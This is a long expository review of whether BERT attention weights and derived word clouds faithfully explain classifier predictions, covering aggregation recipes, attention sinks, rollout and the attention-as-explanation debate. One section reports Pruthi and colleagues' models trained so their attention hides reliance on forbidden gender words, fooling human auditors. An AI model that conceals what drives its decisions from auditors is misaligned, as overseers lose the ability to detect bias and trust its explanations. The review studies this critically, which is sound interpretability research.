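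In the published clouds, "routine perform" is a prominent term for Substitution, and one of the theories behind the experts' votes holds that technology replaces routine tasks. "Routine" may mark work that really is repetitive, or it may have prompted experts to vote Substitution whenever they saw it. "Perform routine maintenance on machinery" and "Perform maintenance on machinery" could describe the same job. If removing "routine" changed the label, both the experts' votes and the model would need checking.

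## How attention weights are turned into a word cloud

A word cloud needs one number for each word, but BERT produces thousands of attention weights for a single sentence. For example, "Load pallets onto trucks." has seven tokens if BERT keeps every word whole: four words, a full stop and the two special tokens. Each of the 144 attention heads produces a seven-by-seven table, in which each row shows how one token divides its attention among all seven, so the sentence has 7,056 weights in total.

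Xu and colleagues don't explain how they turned such tables into word clouds. Other researchers have described their methods, which differ at nearly every step.

### From 144 tables to one number per word

Many researchers use only the last layer. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) uses a typical method. It averages the classification token's row of attention weights across the last layer's heads and gives each word the resulting weight. The reasoning is that everything the classifier uses has to pass through that token.

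A standard BERT classifier uses only the classification token's final state, so that token's row is the only one of the last layer's seven rows that can affect the label of the seven-token sentence. Some recipes include the other rows anyway. *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT* (2021) averages the last layer's heads and then keeps the words whose average attention, over all rows, is above the mean. If its classifiers worked in the standard way, most of the weights in that average had no influence on the label. In earlier layers, every row can affect the label because later layers build on the results.

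Averaging the heads also obscures those that specialise. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found a head in the eighth layer that links objects to verbs. For 87 percent of direct objects, the word with the largest weight was the right verb, as when "pallets" attends to "load". If one head gives a word a weight of 0.60 and the other eleven give it 0.01, the average is only 0.06. But using single heads isn't obviously better, since a large weight in a head like this one reflects grammar and would be there whatever the label.

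BERT also splits less common words into pieces, as it did with about 8 percent of the words in one of Clark and colleagues' datasets. Clark and colleagues add up the weights on a word's pieces, while *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT* averages them. If three pieces have weights of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.01, the word gets 0.09 by the first method and 0.03 by the second. The size of a long technical word in the cloud therefore depends partly on which method is used.

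The last two choices are which tokens to leave out and how to combine the scores from thousands of texts. With only two options for each of the six choices (layer, rows, heads, word pieces, filtering and combining), the same model and statements can produce 64 different clouds.

### A recipe with every step written down

Tan and Kok (2025) specify their method in *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*. Their model, TinyXRA, predicts how risky a company's shares will be from the section of its annual report where managers discuss the results. It uses TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to turn each sentence into a vector. A separate attention mechanism then gives each sentence a weight, and the model combines the weighted sentences into one risk score.

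The word cloud starts from the two kinds of weight. For each sentence, Tan and Kok take the classification token's row in TinyBERT's last layer and average it over the 12 heads. They multiply each token's weight by the weight of its sentence:

$$\gamma_{i,j}=\alpha_{s,i}\,\alpha_{w,i,j}$$

Each token's score is $\alpha_{s,i}\,\alpha_{w,i,j}$, where $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight of sentence $i$ and $\alpha_{w,i,j}$ is the weight of token $j$ in that sentence. For example, a token with a weight of 0.10 in a sentence with a weight of 0.05 scores 0.005. The method keeps the top 30 percent of tokens in each report by this score, then drops stop words and punctuation.

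Next they sort the reports into low, medium and high risk by the model's own predictions, and add up each word's scores within each group. From each total they subtract the word's largest total in any other group:

$$\text{freq}_g^{\text{new}}(w)=\text{freq}_g(w)-\max_{h\neq g}\text{freq}_h(w)$$

Only words with a positive result appear in the cloud. If "dividend" totals 9 in the low-risk group, 5 in the medium group and 1 in the high-risk group, it appears in the low-risk cloud with a size of 4 and is left out of the other two. This step removes many of the common words that fill a one-class cloud.

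However, the subtraction uses raw totals, and the groups differ in size. The cut-offs are the 30th and 70th percentiles, so the medium group holds 40 percent of the reports and each of the others 30 percent. A word with the same score in every report would have totals in the ratio 4:3:3. It would keep a quarter of its total in the medium-risk cloud, although it doesn't distinguish medium-risk companies from the others. The effect would be stronger with the experts' labels for the original job tasks, where a word with the same score in every statement would keep 39 percent of its total in the Complementarity cloud because that class is the largest. Dividing each total by the number of texts in the group would fix this.

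Tan and Kok's low-risk cloud for 2023 features "earnings", "rental", "deposits", "loans" and "dividend". They connect these words to the rise in US interest rates and treat the fit with economic principles as strong validation of the model. As with the job tasks, the fit makes the cloud plausible but doesn't show what the model relied on. The words might simply identify banks and property companies, which would be a good way to predict low volatility without using what managers wrote about risk.

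### What happened when they removed the words

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Tan and Kok tested their attention scores. They removed a growing share of the most highly attended words from the reports and measured how well the model still predicted risk, across seven test years, four risk measures and five training runs. Before any removal, the average F1 for volatility, the easiest measure to predict, was between 67.6 and 78.1 percent depending on the year. As words were removed, F1 and two rank correlations fell in every year, steeply at first and then more gradually. Removing the most highly attended sentences had a similar effect, and for two of the risk measures F1 dropped sharply a second time at around 80 percent removal. Tan and Kok show the size of the drops only in graphs.

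They call this "compelling evidence" that attention highlights content that influences the predictions. The test supports the weaker claim that the highly attended words together contain information needed for the predictions. To show that attention picks out the most important words, they would also have had to remove the same number of random or low-attention words and find a smaller drop, but they report no such control. The steep initial drop is encouraging, since random gaps in a long report might do little harm at first, but without the comparison it is hard to know how much of the drop comes from choosing words by attention.

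The test also does not evaluate the cloud itself. It ranks words within each report, while the cloud shows what is left after the filtering, adding and subtracting. A word such as "company" could have high attention in every report, and the subtraction would then shrink it or delete it from the cloud, even if removing the word from the reports hurt accuracy. A word could also dominate the low-risk cloud because it occurs in thousands of reports, even if it has little effect on any one prediction.

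Two other results suggest that the attention weights aren't essential for predicting volatility. Replacing the sentence weighting with a simple rule that takes the largest value in each position of the token vectors gave a slightly higher F1 in five of the seven years, though the attention version did better on average across all four risk measures. A simple classifier using TF-IDF word scores also beat TinyXRA on volatility in 2018, 2021 and 2022.

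### Adding up weights mixes them with frequency

A word's total depends on both how often it occurs and how much attention it gets each time. Suppose "provide" occurs 200 times with a weight of 0.02 and "load" occurs ten times with a weight of 0.2. The totals are 4 and 2, so "provide" is twice as large in the cloud, although "load" gets ten times as much attention each time it appears. A reader who takes size as a sign of attention per occurrence would rank the two words in the wrong order.

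Averaging the weights puts "load" ahead, but it can make rare words too prominent, as log-odds ratios do. A word that occurs once, with a weight of 0.5, would be larger than both. A cloud could avoid this choice by showing frequency and average weight separately, for instance as size and colour.

Statement length also affects the weights. The weights in a row always add up to 1, so tokens in a short statement get larger weights on average. If the classification token spread its attention evenly, each token would get 0.14 in a seven-token statement and 0.05 in a twenty-token one. Words that tend to occur in short statements would look important even if the model gave them no more weight than the other words in those statements.

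Attention weights could realistically be almost even. Clark and colleagues found that in BERT, before any training on a classification task, the classification token's attention in the last layer was very broad. Its entropy was 3.89 nats, equivalent to equal weights on about 49 tokens, in texts of up to 128 tokens. A word cloud made from such weights would look much like one made from word counts. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns BERT into a classifier, may concentrate the weights on fewer tokens. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks and found that the last two layers changed the most on six of them.

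Researchers can check how much attention contributes to a particular word cloud by redrawing it with the same filters but equal weights for all the tokens in each statement. If the two clouds look alike, the original mostly showed word frequency and statement length.

### Attention weights have no sign

Attention weights are always positive, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against a label. In the earlier statement about entering children's attendance into a database, "children" might get a large weight and count towards Negligibility, but the model could still choose Substitution because "entering" and "database" outweigh it. When researchers add up the weights by label, the weight for "children" is then added to the Substitution cloud, even though the word pushed the model towards Negligibility.

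The classification token has only one row of weights per head, and the model uses it for all three labels at once, so Substitution has no separate set of weights. A word in the Substitution cloud is linked to that label only because the researchers sorted its statement under Substitution, using either the experts' votes or the model's prediction.

Additive attribution methods give each word a score that can be negative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a property of many of these methods called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline, such as an empty text. Suppose the model's output for Substitution is 2.0 for the text and 0.5 for the baseline. The method might divide the difference of 1.5 into 1.1 for "load", 0.8 for "trucks" and −0.4 for "advise". Attention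 weights, by contrast, add up to 1 no matter what the model predicts.

These methods aren't a neutral standard either. Sarpong and Commey argue that they all depend on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Still, a signed score at least has the right form to show which label a word favoured.

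### Most of the attention goes to tokens that aren't words

When Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 passages from Wikipedia through BERT, over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the two together about 1/64 of the attention. Heads in the early layers attended more to the classification token, and those in the deepest layers attended more to full stops and commas.

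Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to the separator would have very little effect on BERT's predictions of masked words. They doubted another explanation, that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other tokens to pick up, because separators put more than 90 percent of their own attention on themselves and each other rather than on the rest of the passage.

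Fine-tuning doesn't remove this pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues looked at the classification token's row in the last layer, the row most recipes use. The separator had the largest weight on four of their seven tasks, and punctuation had the largest on the other three. Weights on the separator were highest for the sentiment task, where BERT labels one sentence at a time, as it does with job tasks. Some heads put more weight on nouns, objects or negations after fine-tuning, but those weights were negligible compared with the ones on special tokens.

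Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and finds sinks in many models besides BERT, including chatbots and image models. It defines a sink as a token that gets a disproportionate share of the attention while carrying little information. In widely used chatbot models the sink is typically the first token, and in BERT it is the separator or the classification token. A common explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the model learns to put the surplus on a token where it does no harm.

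A sink is harmless if its value vector is close to zero, because even a large weight then adds almost nothing to the head's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head that puts all its weight on one token can leave the representation unchanged only if that token's value vector is exactly zero.

Other recent work suggests that sinks sometimes affect a model's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in a Llama model the sink's value vector points away from those of ordinary tokens, so attention to the sink suppresses information. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also interprets the sink as a learned subtraction rather than an operation with no effect. According to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), sinks can add a shared bias to every other token's output even when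 their value vectors are small. These results come from newer generative models, and BERT's separator may behave differently, but they are a reason to check before assuming that attention to a special token has no effect.

### Deleting the special tokens and rescaling

Researchers delete special tokens, such as the separator, because they would otherwise appear very large in the word cloud. Some then rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. The table shows the effect on two invented sets of weights for "Load pallets onto trucks." The special tokens are removed first, followed by the full stop and the stop word "onto".

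| Token | Weight in case A | Weight in case B | Rescaled, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.70 | 0.10 | deleted |
| Classification token | 0.10 | 0.04 | deleted |
| Full stop | 0.10 | 0.04 | deleted |
| "onto" | 0.02 | 0.02 | deleted |
| "load" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| "pallets" | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| "trucks" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The three remaining words got 8 percent of the attention in case A and 80 percent in case B. After rescaling, their weights are identical in both cases. A reader would conclude that "load" received most of the attention in both, although it received 5 percent in case A.

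If the separator really is a no-op, the head in case A was mostly switched off. Deleting the separator is then defensible because it contributed almost nothing, but rescaling is not, because it makes a head that did very little count as much as one that did a lot. Without rescaling, case B would add ten times as much to the cloud as case A. After rescaling, a word's size shows only its share of the attention left once the researchers removed the tokens they didn't want to show.

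Tan and Kok acknowledge that raw attention often highlights function words and punctuation instead of the business terms that users expect. Filtering these out makes the cloud look more sensible, but that appearance is then partly due to the filter, because a stop list would make almost any set of weights on job tasks look like a list of tools, people and activities.

### Why a large weight can have little influence

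Even the weights on ordinary words can mislead, because the vectors in the upper layers mix in information from the rest of the sentence. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of each token's vector still comes from the word at that position by calculating how sensitive the vector was to small changes in each input token. They used 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each. The word's median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12. For 30 percent of the vectors in the last two layers, the largest contributor was a different token.

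The mixing doesn't erase a word's identity. Brunner and colleagues also trained a simple linear mapping to predict the original word from its final vector, which it did correctly for 93 percent of tokens. Crediting a last-layer weight to the word at that position therefore has some basis, but it overstates how much of the weight belongs to that word. Job tasks are usually shorter than the examples in the study, so each word has fewer neighbours to mix in and might account for a larger share of its final vector.

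They also proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in the standard BERT), many different sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. When they removed the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, the peak on the separator vanished. Few task statements have more than 64 tokens, and for shorter ones this correction normally changes nothing, so it can't clean up their word clouds.

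The size of the value vectors creates a further gap. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a token's contribution is its weight times a vector, so the weight alone is only half the story. The paper proposes measuring the length of the product:

$$\|\alpha f(x)\|$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ is the token's value vector after the head has transformed it for output. Suppose the separator has a weight of 0.70 and a vector of length 0.1, and "load" has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4. The separator contributes 0.07 and "load" contributes 0.20, nearly three times as much despite its much smaller weight.

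This length is a better basis for a cloud than the raw weight, and it handles idle sinks without a stop list. But like the raw weight, it has no sign, and it ignores direction. Two equally long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet both words would look large in the cloud. A long vector may also point in a direction that makes no difference to the classifier.

### Following attention through the layers

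The weights of a single layer also leave out what happened in the layers before it. A word can get little direct attention from the classification token and still reach it through other words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced a method called attention rollout to trace these indirect routes. In a common version, which *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) writes out, the calculation is

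$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)}+\tfrac{1}{2}I,\qquad R=\hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

$\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the table of weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, and $L$ is the number of layers. The identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the residual connection, which adds the result of the attention to each token's old vector. Multiplying the tables adds up all the routes from an input word to the classification token.

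Here is an invented model with two layers and three tokens. The rows show where the attention goes.

| | Classification token | "load" | "trucks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 1, "load" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, "trucks" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rollout, classification token | 0.380 | 0.205 | 0.415 |

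A cloud based on the last layer would show "load" (0.5) larger than "trucks" (0.3). Rollout makes "trucks" larger, because the first layer had already mixed a good deal of information from "trucks" into both the classification token and "load".

*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, concludes that rollout approximates a token's contribution better than raw attention does and agrees more closely with gradient-based importance scores. But rollout assumes that tokens combine linearly in proportion to their attention weights, and it ignores the feed-forward network that each vector passes through in every layer. It gives the residual connection exactly half the weight by convention rather than by measurement. It also still averages the heads and produces the same result for every label.

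*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for how the model's hidden states change. Rollout leaves out the size and direction of the value vectors. If the separator gets 70 percent of the attention in layer after layer, rollout passes all of it on, even where the separator's value vector is so small that it adds almost nothing.

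## Experiments that change the attention weights

If attention weights explain a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction. In 2019, several research groups began to test this on trained classifiers, and their papers started a dispute that has not quite ended. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) still describe it as a debate in their survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, which now covers papers up to 2025.

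Most of the early experiments used a simpler model than BERT. A recurrent network, usually a BiLSTM, reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the results, and a final step turns the sum into a prediction:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the word's attention weight, $\theta$ is the set of classifier parameters, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. Each word has only one weight, so there is no need to choose among 144 attention heads.

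### Very different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two requirements for using attention weights as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested both requirements on seven classification tasks, with texts that included film reviews, news articles and hospital records, and on question answering and natural language inference.

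To test the first requirement, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in each input word. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when the rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. In the BiLSTM classifiers, the mean tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and the predicted class. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, it was about 0.4, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 70 percent of word pairs. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the mean tau rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

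Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, so many irrelevant words in arbitrary order can lower it. Jain and Wallace concede this, but reply that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. On average, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might still match the other measures on the few most important words, which are the ones a word cloud shows.

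For the second requirement, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing anything else and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was often tiny, even in texts where one word had received most of the weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the predicted probability within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the difference came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times.

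Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, show how this can happen. Because the last step is linear, they could calculate what the model would predict if a single hidden state received all the attention. In an ordinary BiLSTM, most words, even neutral ones, gave nearly the same prediction on their own as the whole text did, because the network had already spread the information that determines the label across all the hidden states.

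Suppose the hidden states for "load", "trucks" and "daily" have scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 for a routine label. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88. Swapping the weights on "load" and "daily" raises the sum to 2.07 and the probability to 0.89. If the scores were instead 2.5, 0 and 0, the same swap would cut the probability from 0.88 to 0.56.

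The main exception was a task in which the model decided from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in such records are almost enough to determine the label, so the model has to attend to them. When the model had predicted no diabetes, there were no such words, and very different weights again gave the same prediction.

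They also acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that how high a correlation should be is subjective. They add that their search may have found weights that the attention layer would almost never produce, and that they studied mainly recurrent networks, with only a few kinds of attention.

### Four tests in attention's defence

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately, so they did not show that any one model would produce such weights. An average IMDb film review has 179 tokens, and a classifier with two labels reduces them to a single number, so many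 sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

They propose four tests. In the simplest, they train the same LSTM with equal attention weights on all words. On two news tasks this made almost no difference (F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped those tasks, reasoning that attention can't explain a model that performs about as well without it.

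A second test retrains the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. They were surprisingly stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace look less remarkable.

The third test gives the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this model too. For the fourth, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. Its training minimises

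$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second goal counts. The table gives F1 scores for the tasks they kept. The last three columns show the simpler model with three sets of weights.

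| Task | Average length in tokens | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia (acute or chronic) | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
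| SST sentences | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models that kept the original model's F1 while their attention weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69. But increasing the divergence usually changed the predictions, and at a given divergence they changed more than in the text-by-text search. On three of the four tasks, the simpler model also performed much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training teaches attention something real about which words matter.

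That conclusion seems right for the long texts, but the evidence is weaker for short ones. On SST, the LSTM's weights improved the simpler model by only 1.2 points over equal weights, which could be chance with 1,725 test sentences. SST was also the task on which an adversary could change the LSTM's weights most freely. And weights that help the simpler model find useful words don't show that the LSTM relied on those words, because it may have obtained the same information from neighbouring hidden states.

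### Where the weights are the only route

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tried to reconcile the two sides by also testing tasks other than single-text classification. In recurrent models that classify one text, using equal weights in both training and testing lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points, while shuffling the learned weights at test time lowered it by 4.2. On natural language inference, where the model compares two sentences, equal weights lowered accuracy by 41.8 points.

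Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between single-text tasks and other tasks by proving that attention over a single text amounts to a gate, a component that scales each hidden state up or down using only that text. When there are two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other. The researchers conclude that attention weights don't reflect a model's reasoning in single-text tasks but can in other tasks.

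The design of the models partly explains the size of the drop. In the inference model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can influence the result only through the weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, and accuracy fell from 75.7 percent to about a third, which is what guessing among three labels would give. The experiment shows that attention weights matter greatly when information has no other way through. It doesn't show that a gate explains nothing, since a gate that shuts out a word's hidden state does affect the prediction. The proof also assumes a fixed query, whereas BERT computes its queries from the text, so the proof doesn't settle the question for BERT.

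### How many weights it takes to flip a decision

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero, starting with the largest, until the model changed its decision. After each step they rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. They tested models that sort questions and reviews into five or ten classes. If attention ranks a model's hidden states by importance, removing the few with the largest weights should change its decision.

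Serrano and Smith compared removing the most highly weighted sentence with removing a random one in a set of models that apply attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. In 8 to 12 percent of the texts, only removing the top sentence changed the decision. It was much rarer for only the random removal to change it, so the largest weight gives some indication of which sentence affects the decision. But in 84 to 90 percent of the texts, neither removal changed the decision, although these models typically weight ten sentences or fewer.

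They then removed the attention weights in other orders. In every model with an encoder that mixes context into the hidden states, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals to flip the decision than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In 10 of these 16 models, it did so in more than half of the test texts. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but in models that attend directly to words, the decision often didn't change until most of the weights were gone.

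Decisions flipped after fewer removals when Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which each word's hidden state draws on only two neighbours on either side. With no encoder, decisions flipped after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. This fits the jump in correlation that Jain and Wallace found with their simple encoder. Attention weights are most informative about words when each hidden state mainly represents one word.

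Serrano and Smith call their standard low because they tested only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states, not whether it correctly ranks the original words. They did not test the kind of attention BERT uses, which has many heads in every layer, and they note that it might behave differently.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could build a model whose attention weights mislead an auditor. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

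$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{\top}m)$$

The vector $m$ has a 1 for every forbidden word and a 0 for every other word, so $\alpha^{\top}m$ is the total attention on forbidden words. If they receive half the attention, the penalty is 0.69λ, and if they receive 1 percent, it is 0.01λ. The penalty applies to the attention weights, so the model can still use the forbidden words while giving them little attention.

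In one task, the model read a short biography and decided whether the person was a physician or a surgeon. Most of the surgeons in the data were men. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender an even better predictor of occupation, then forbade attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". Their other tasks were identifying a person's gender, judging a film-review sentence placed next to an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and predicting university admission from a reference letter. Accuracy was lower without the forbidden words in every task, so they knew the words helped. The table shows their results for BERT, with attention averaged over the heads.

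| Task | Accuracy without forbidden words | Accuracy, normal training | Attention on forbidden words | Accuracy, trained to hide | Attention on forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender in biographies | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| Film-review sentence | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | below 0.01% |
| Reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 76.2% | below 0.1% |

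In the film-review task, every word of the review was forbidden. BERT still classified more than 90 percent of the examples correctly, with almost no visible attention on the review, the only sentence that contained the answer.

An auditor would do no better by checking each head separately. In the normally trained physician-or-surgeon model, the largest share of attention that any head gave to gender words averaged 99.7 percent, while the mean over heads was 13.9 percent. Pruthi and colleagues penalised this largest share in a second set of models, and it fell below 0.001 percent. Those models had an accuracy of 97.1 percent.

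Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models got around the penalty. Recurrent networks copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. A BiLSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99 percent of the time after all attention weights on gender pronouns were set to zero. Models that couldn't pass information between words made the vectors of the forbidden words longer, so even a tiny weight left them with an effect. It is less clear how BERT got around the penalty. They blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words but let the classification token attend to both, and they don't specify which layers the penalty covered. If it covered only the last layer, the classification token could have collected the information in an earlier one.

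They then showed three graduate students highlighted biographies from the BiLSTM models, 50 for each kind of attention. With the original weights, the students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they judged that it had influenced none, although the model relied on gender just as much. The students rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 for the originals. Three students is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

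Low attention to a word can't show that a model doesn't use it, at least when the auditor doesn't control how the developer trained the model. The normally trained models did put attention on gender words, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training conceals which words a model uses, and nobody has suggested that Xu and colleagues penalised any words. But normal models have the same routes for carrying information that the manipulated models used, so the classifier may still be using a phrase typical of GPT-4 even if the phrase is missing from a word cloud.

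### Attempts to make attention more faithful

If recurrent networks spread information too widely, one solution is to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways to do this. One penalises the distance between a word's hidden state and its original vector, and another trains the network to guess masked words while it learns the classification task. They then repeated the shuffling test, hoping that it would do more damage this time.

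On SST, where the sentences averaged 17 words, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 5.0 points for the ordinary LSTM, 18.0 points with the distance penalty and 15.6 points with word guessing. The attention weights of the modified models therefore have much more influence on the predictions. Normal performance fell slightly, from 84.2 to 83.5 with the distance penalty and 82.8 with word guessing.

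Attention weights can have more influence on a prediction without being faithful to the words. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful weights as those that fall on words a human reader would consider relevant, but Jacovi and Goldberg's term for that is plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder call the method "by no means foolproof". In their preliminary tests with deeper networks, each layer added to an ordinary model reduced the effect of shuffling the weights. With three layers, shuffling lowered the score on SST by only 0.7 points. This trend is not encouraging for BERT, which has twelve layers, but it may not continue there because BERT's layers are of a different kind.

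Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, included BERT. They placed a separate attention layer on top of it and multiplied each word's contribution by a learned score $s_{x_i}$ that depends only on the word and not on its context:

$$c=\sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_{x_i}$$

To evaluate the change, they removed words from the input in order of importance until the decision flipped. With plain attention, BERT did worst of five encoders, requiring the removal of 59 percent of the tokens on average, against 41 percent for a simple network that treats each word separately. The simplest version of their method reduced BERT's figure to 46 percent. When they ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient, the method reduced the figure from 52 percent to 29 percent.

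The gains were uneven, and for short sentences, ranking tokens by attention weights alone did not improve. On SST, averaged over the encoders, this ranking required removing 45 percent of the tokens before the change and 49 percent after it. Only the rankings that used gradients improved. A word cloud drawn from the new weights would therefore have no clear benefit for texts the length of a job task.

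*Learning to Explain* (2026) leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network to convert BERT's attention patterns into word scores that match the words human annotators marked as reasons. Because the network learns to match people's choices, a good match makes the scores plausible but can't show which words BERT used.

### What later work found in transformers

*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) examined BERT's own attention heads after fine-tuning. Its method raises a head's weights gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each weight along the way. In its example, the largest attention weights are not the ones that contribute most to the prediction. This is close to the running case because it concerns a BERT classifier's own attention, but one head in one example can't show how common the mismatch is.

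*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined attention weights in a generative language model, comparing cases in which the model followed an instruction not to use a word with cases in which it failed. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model followed the instruction and 0.011 when it failed, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 both times. These are averages over attention heads, so a few important heads could still have differed between the two cases.

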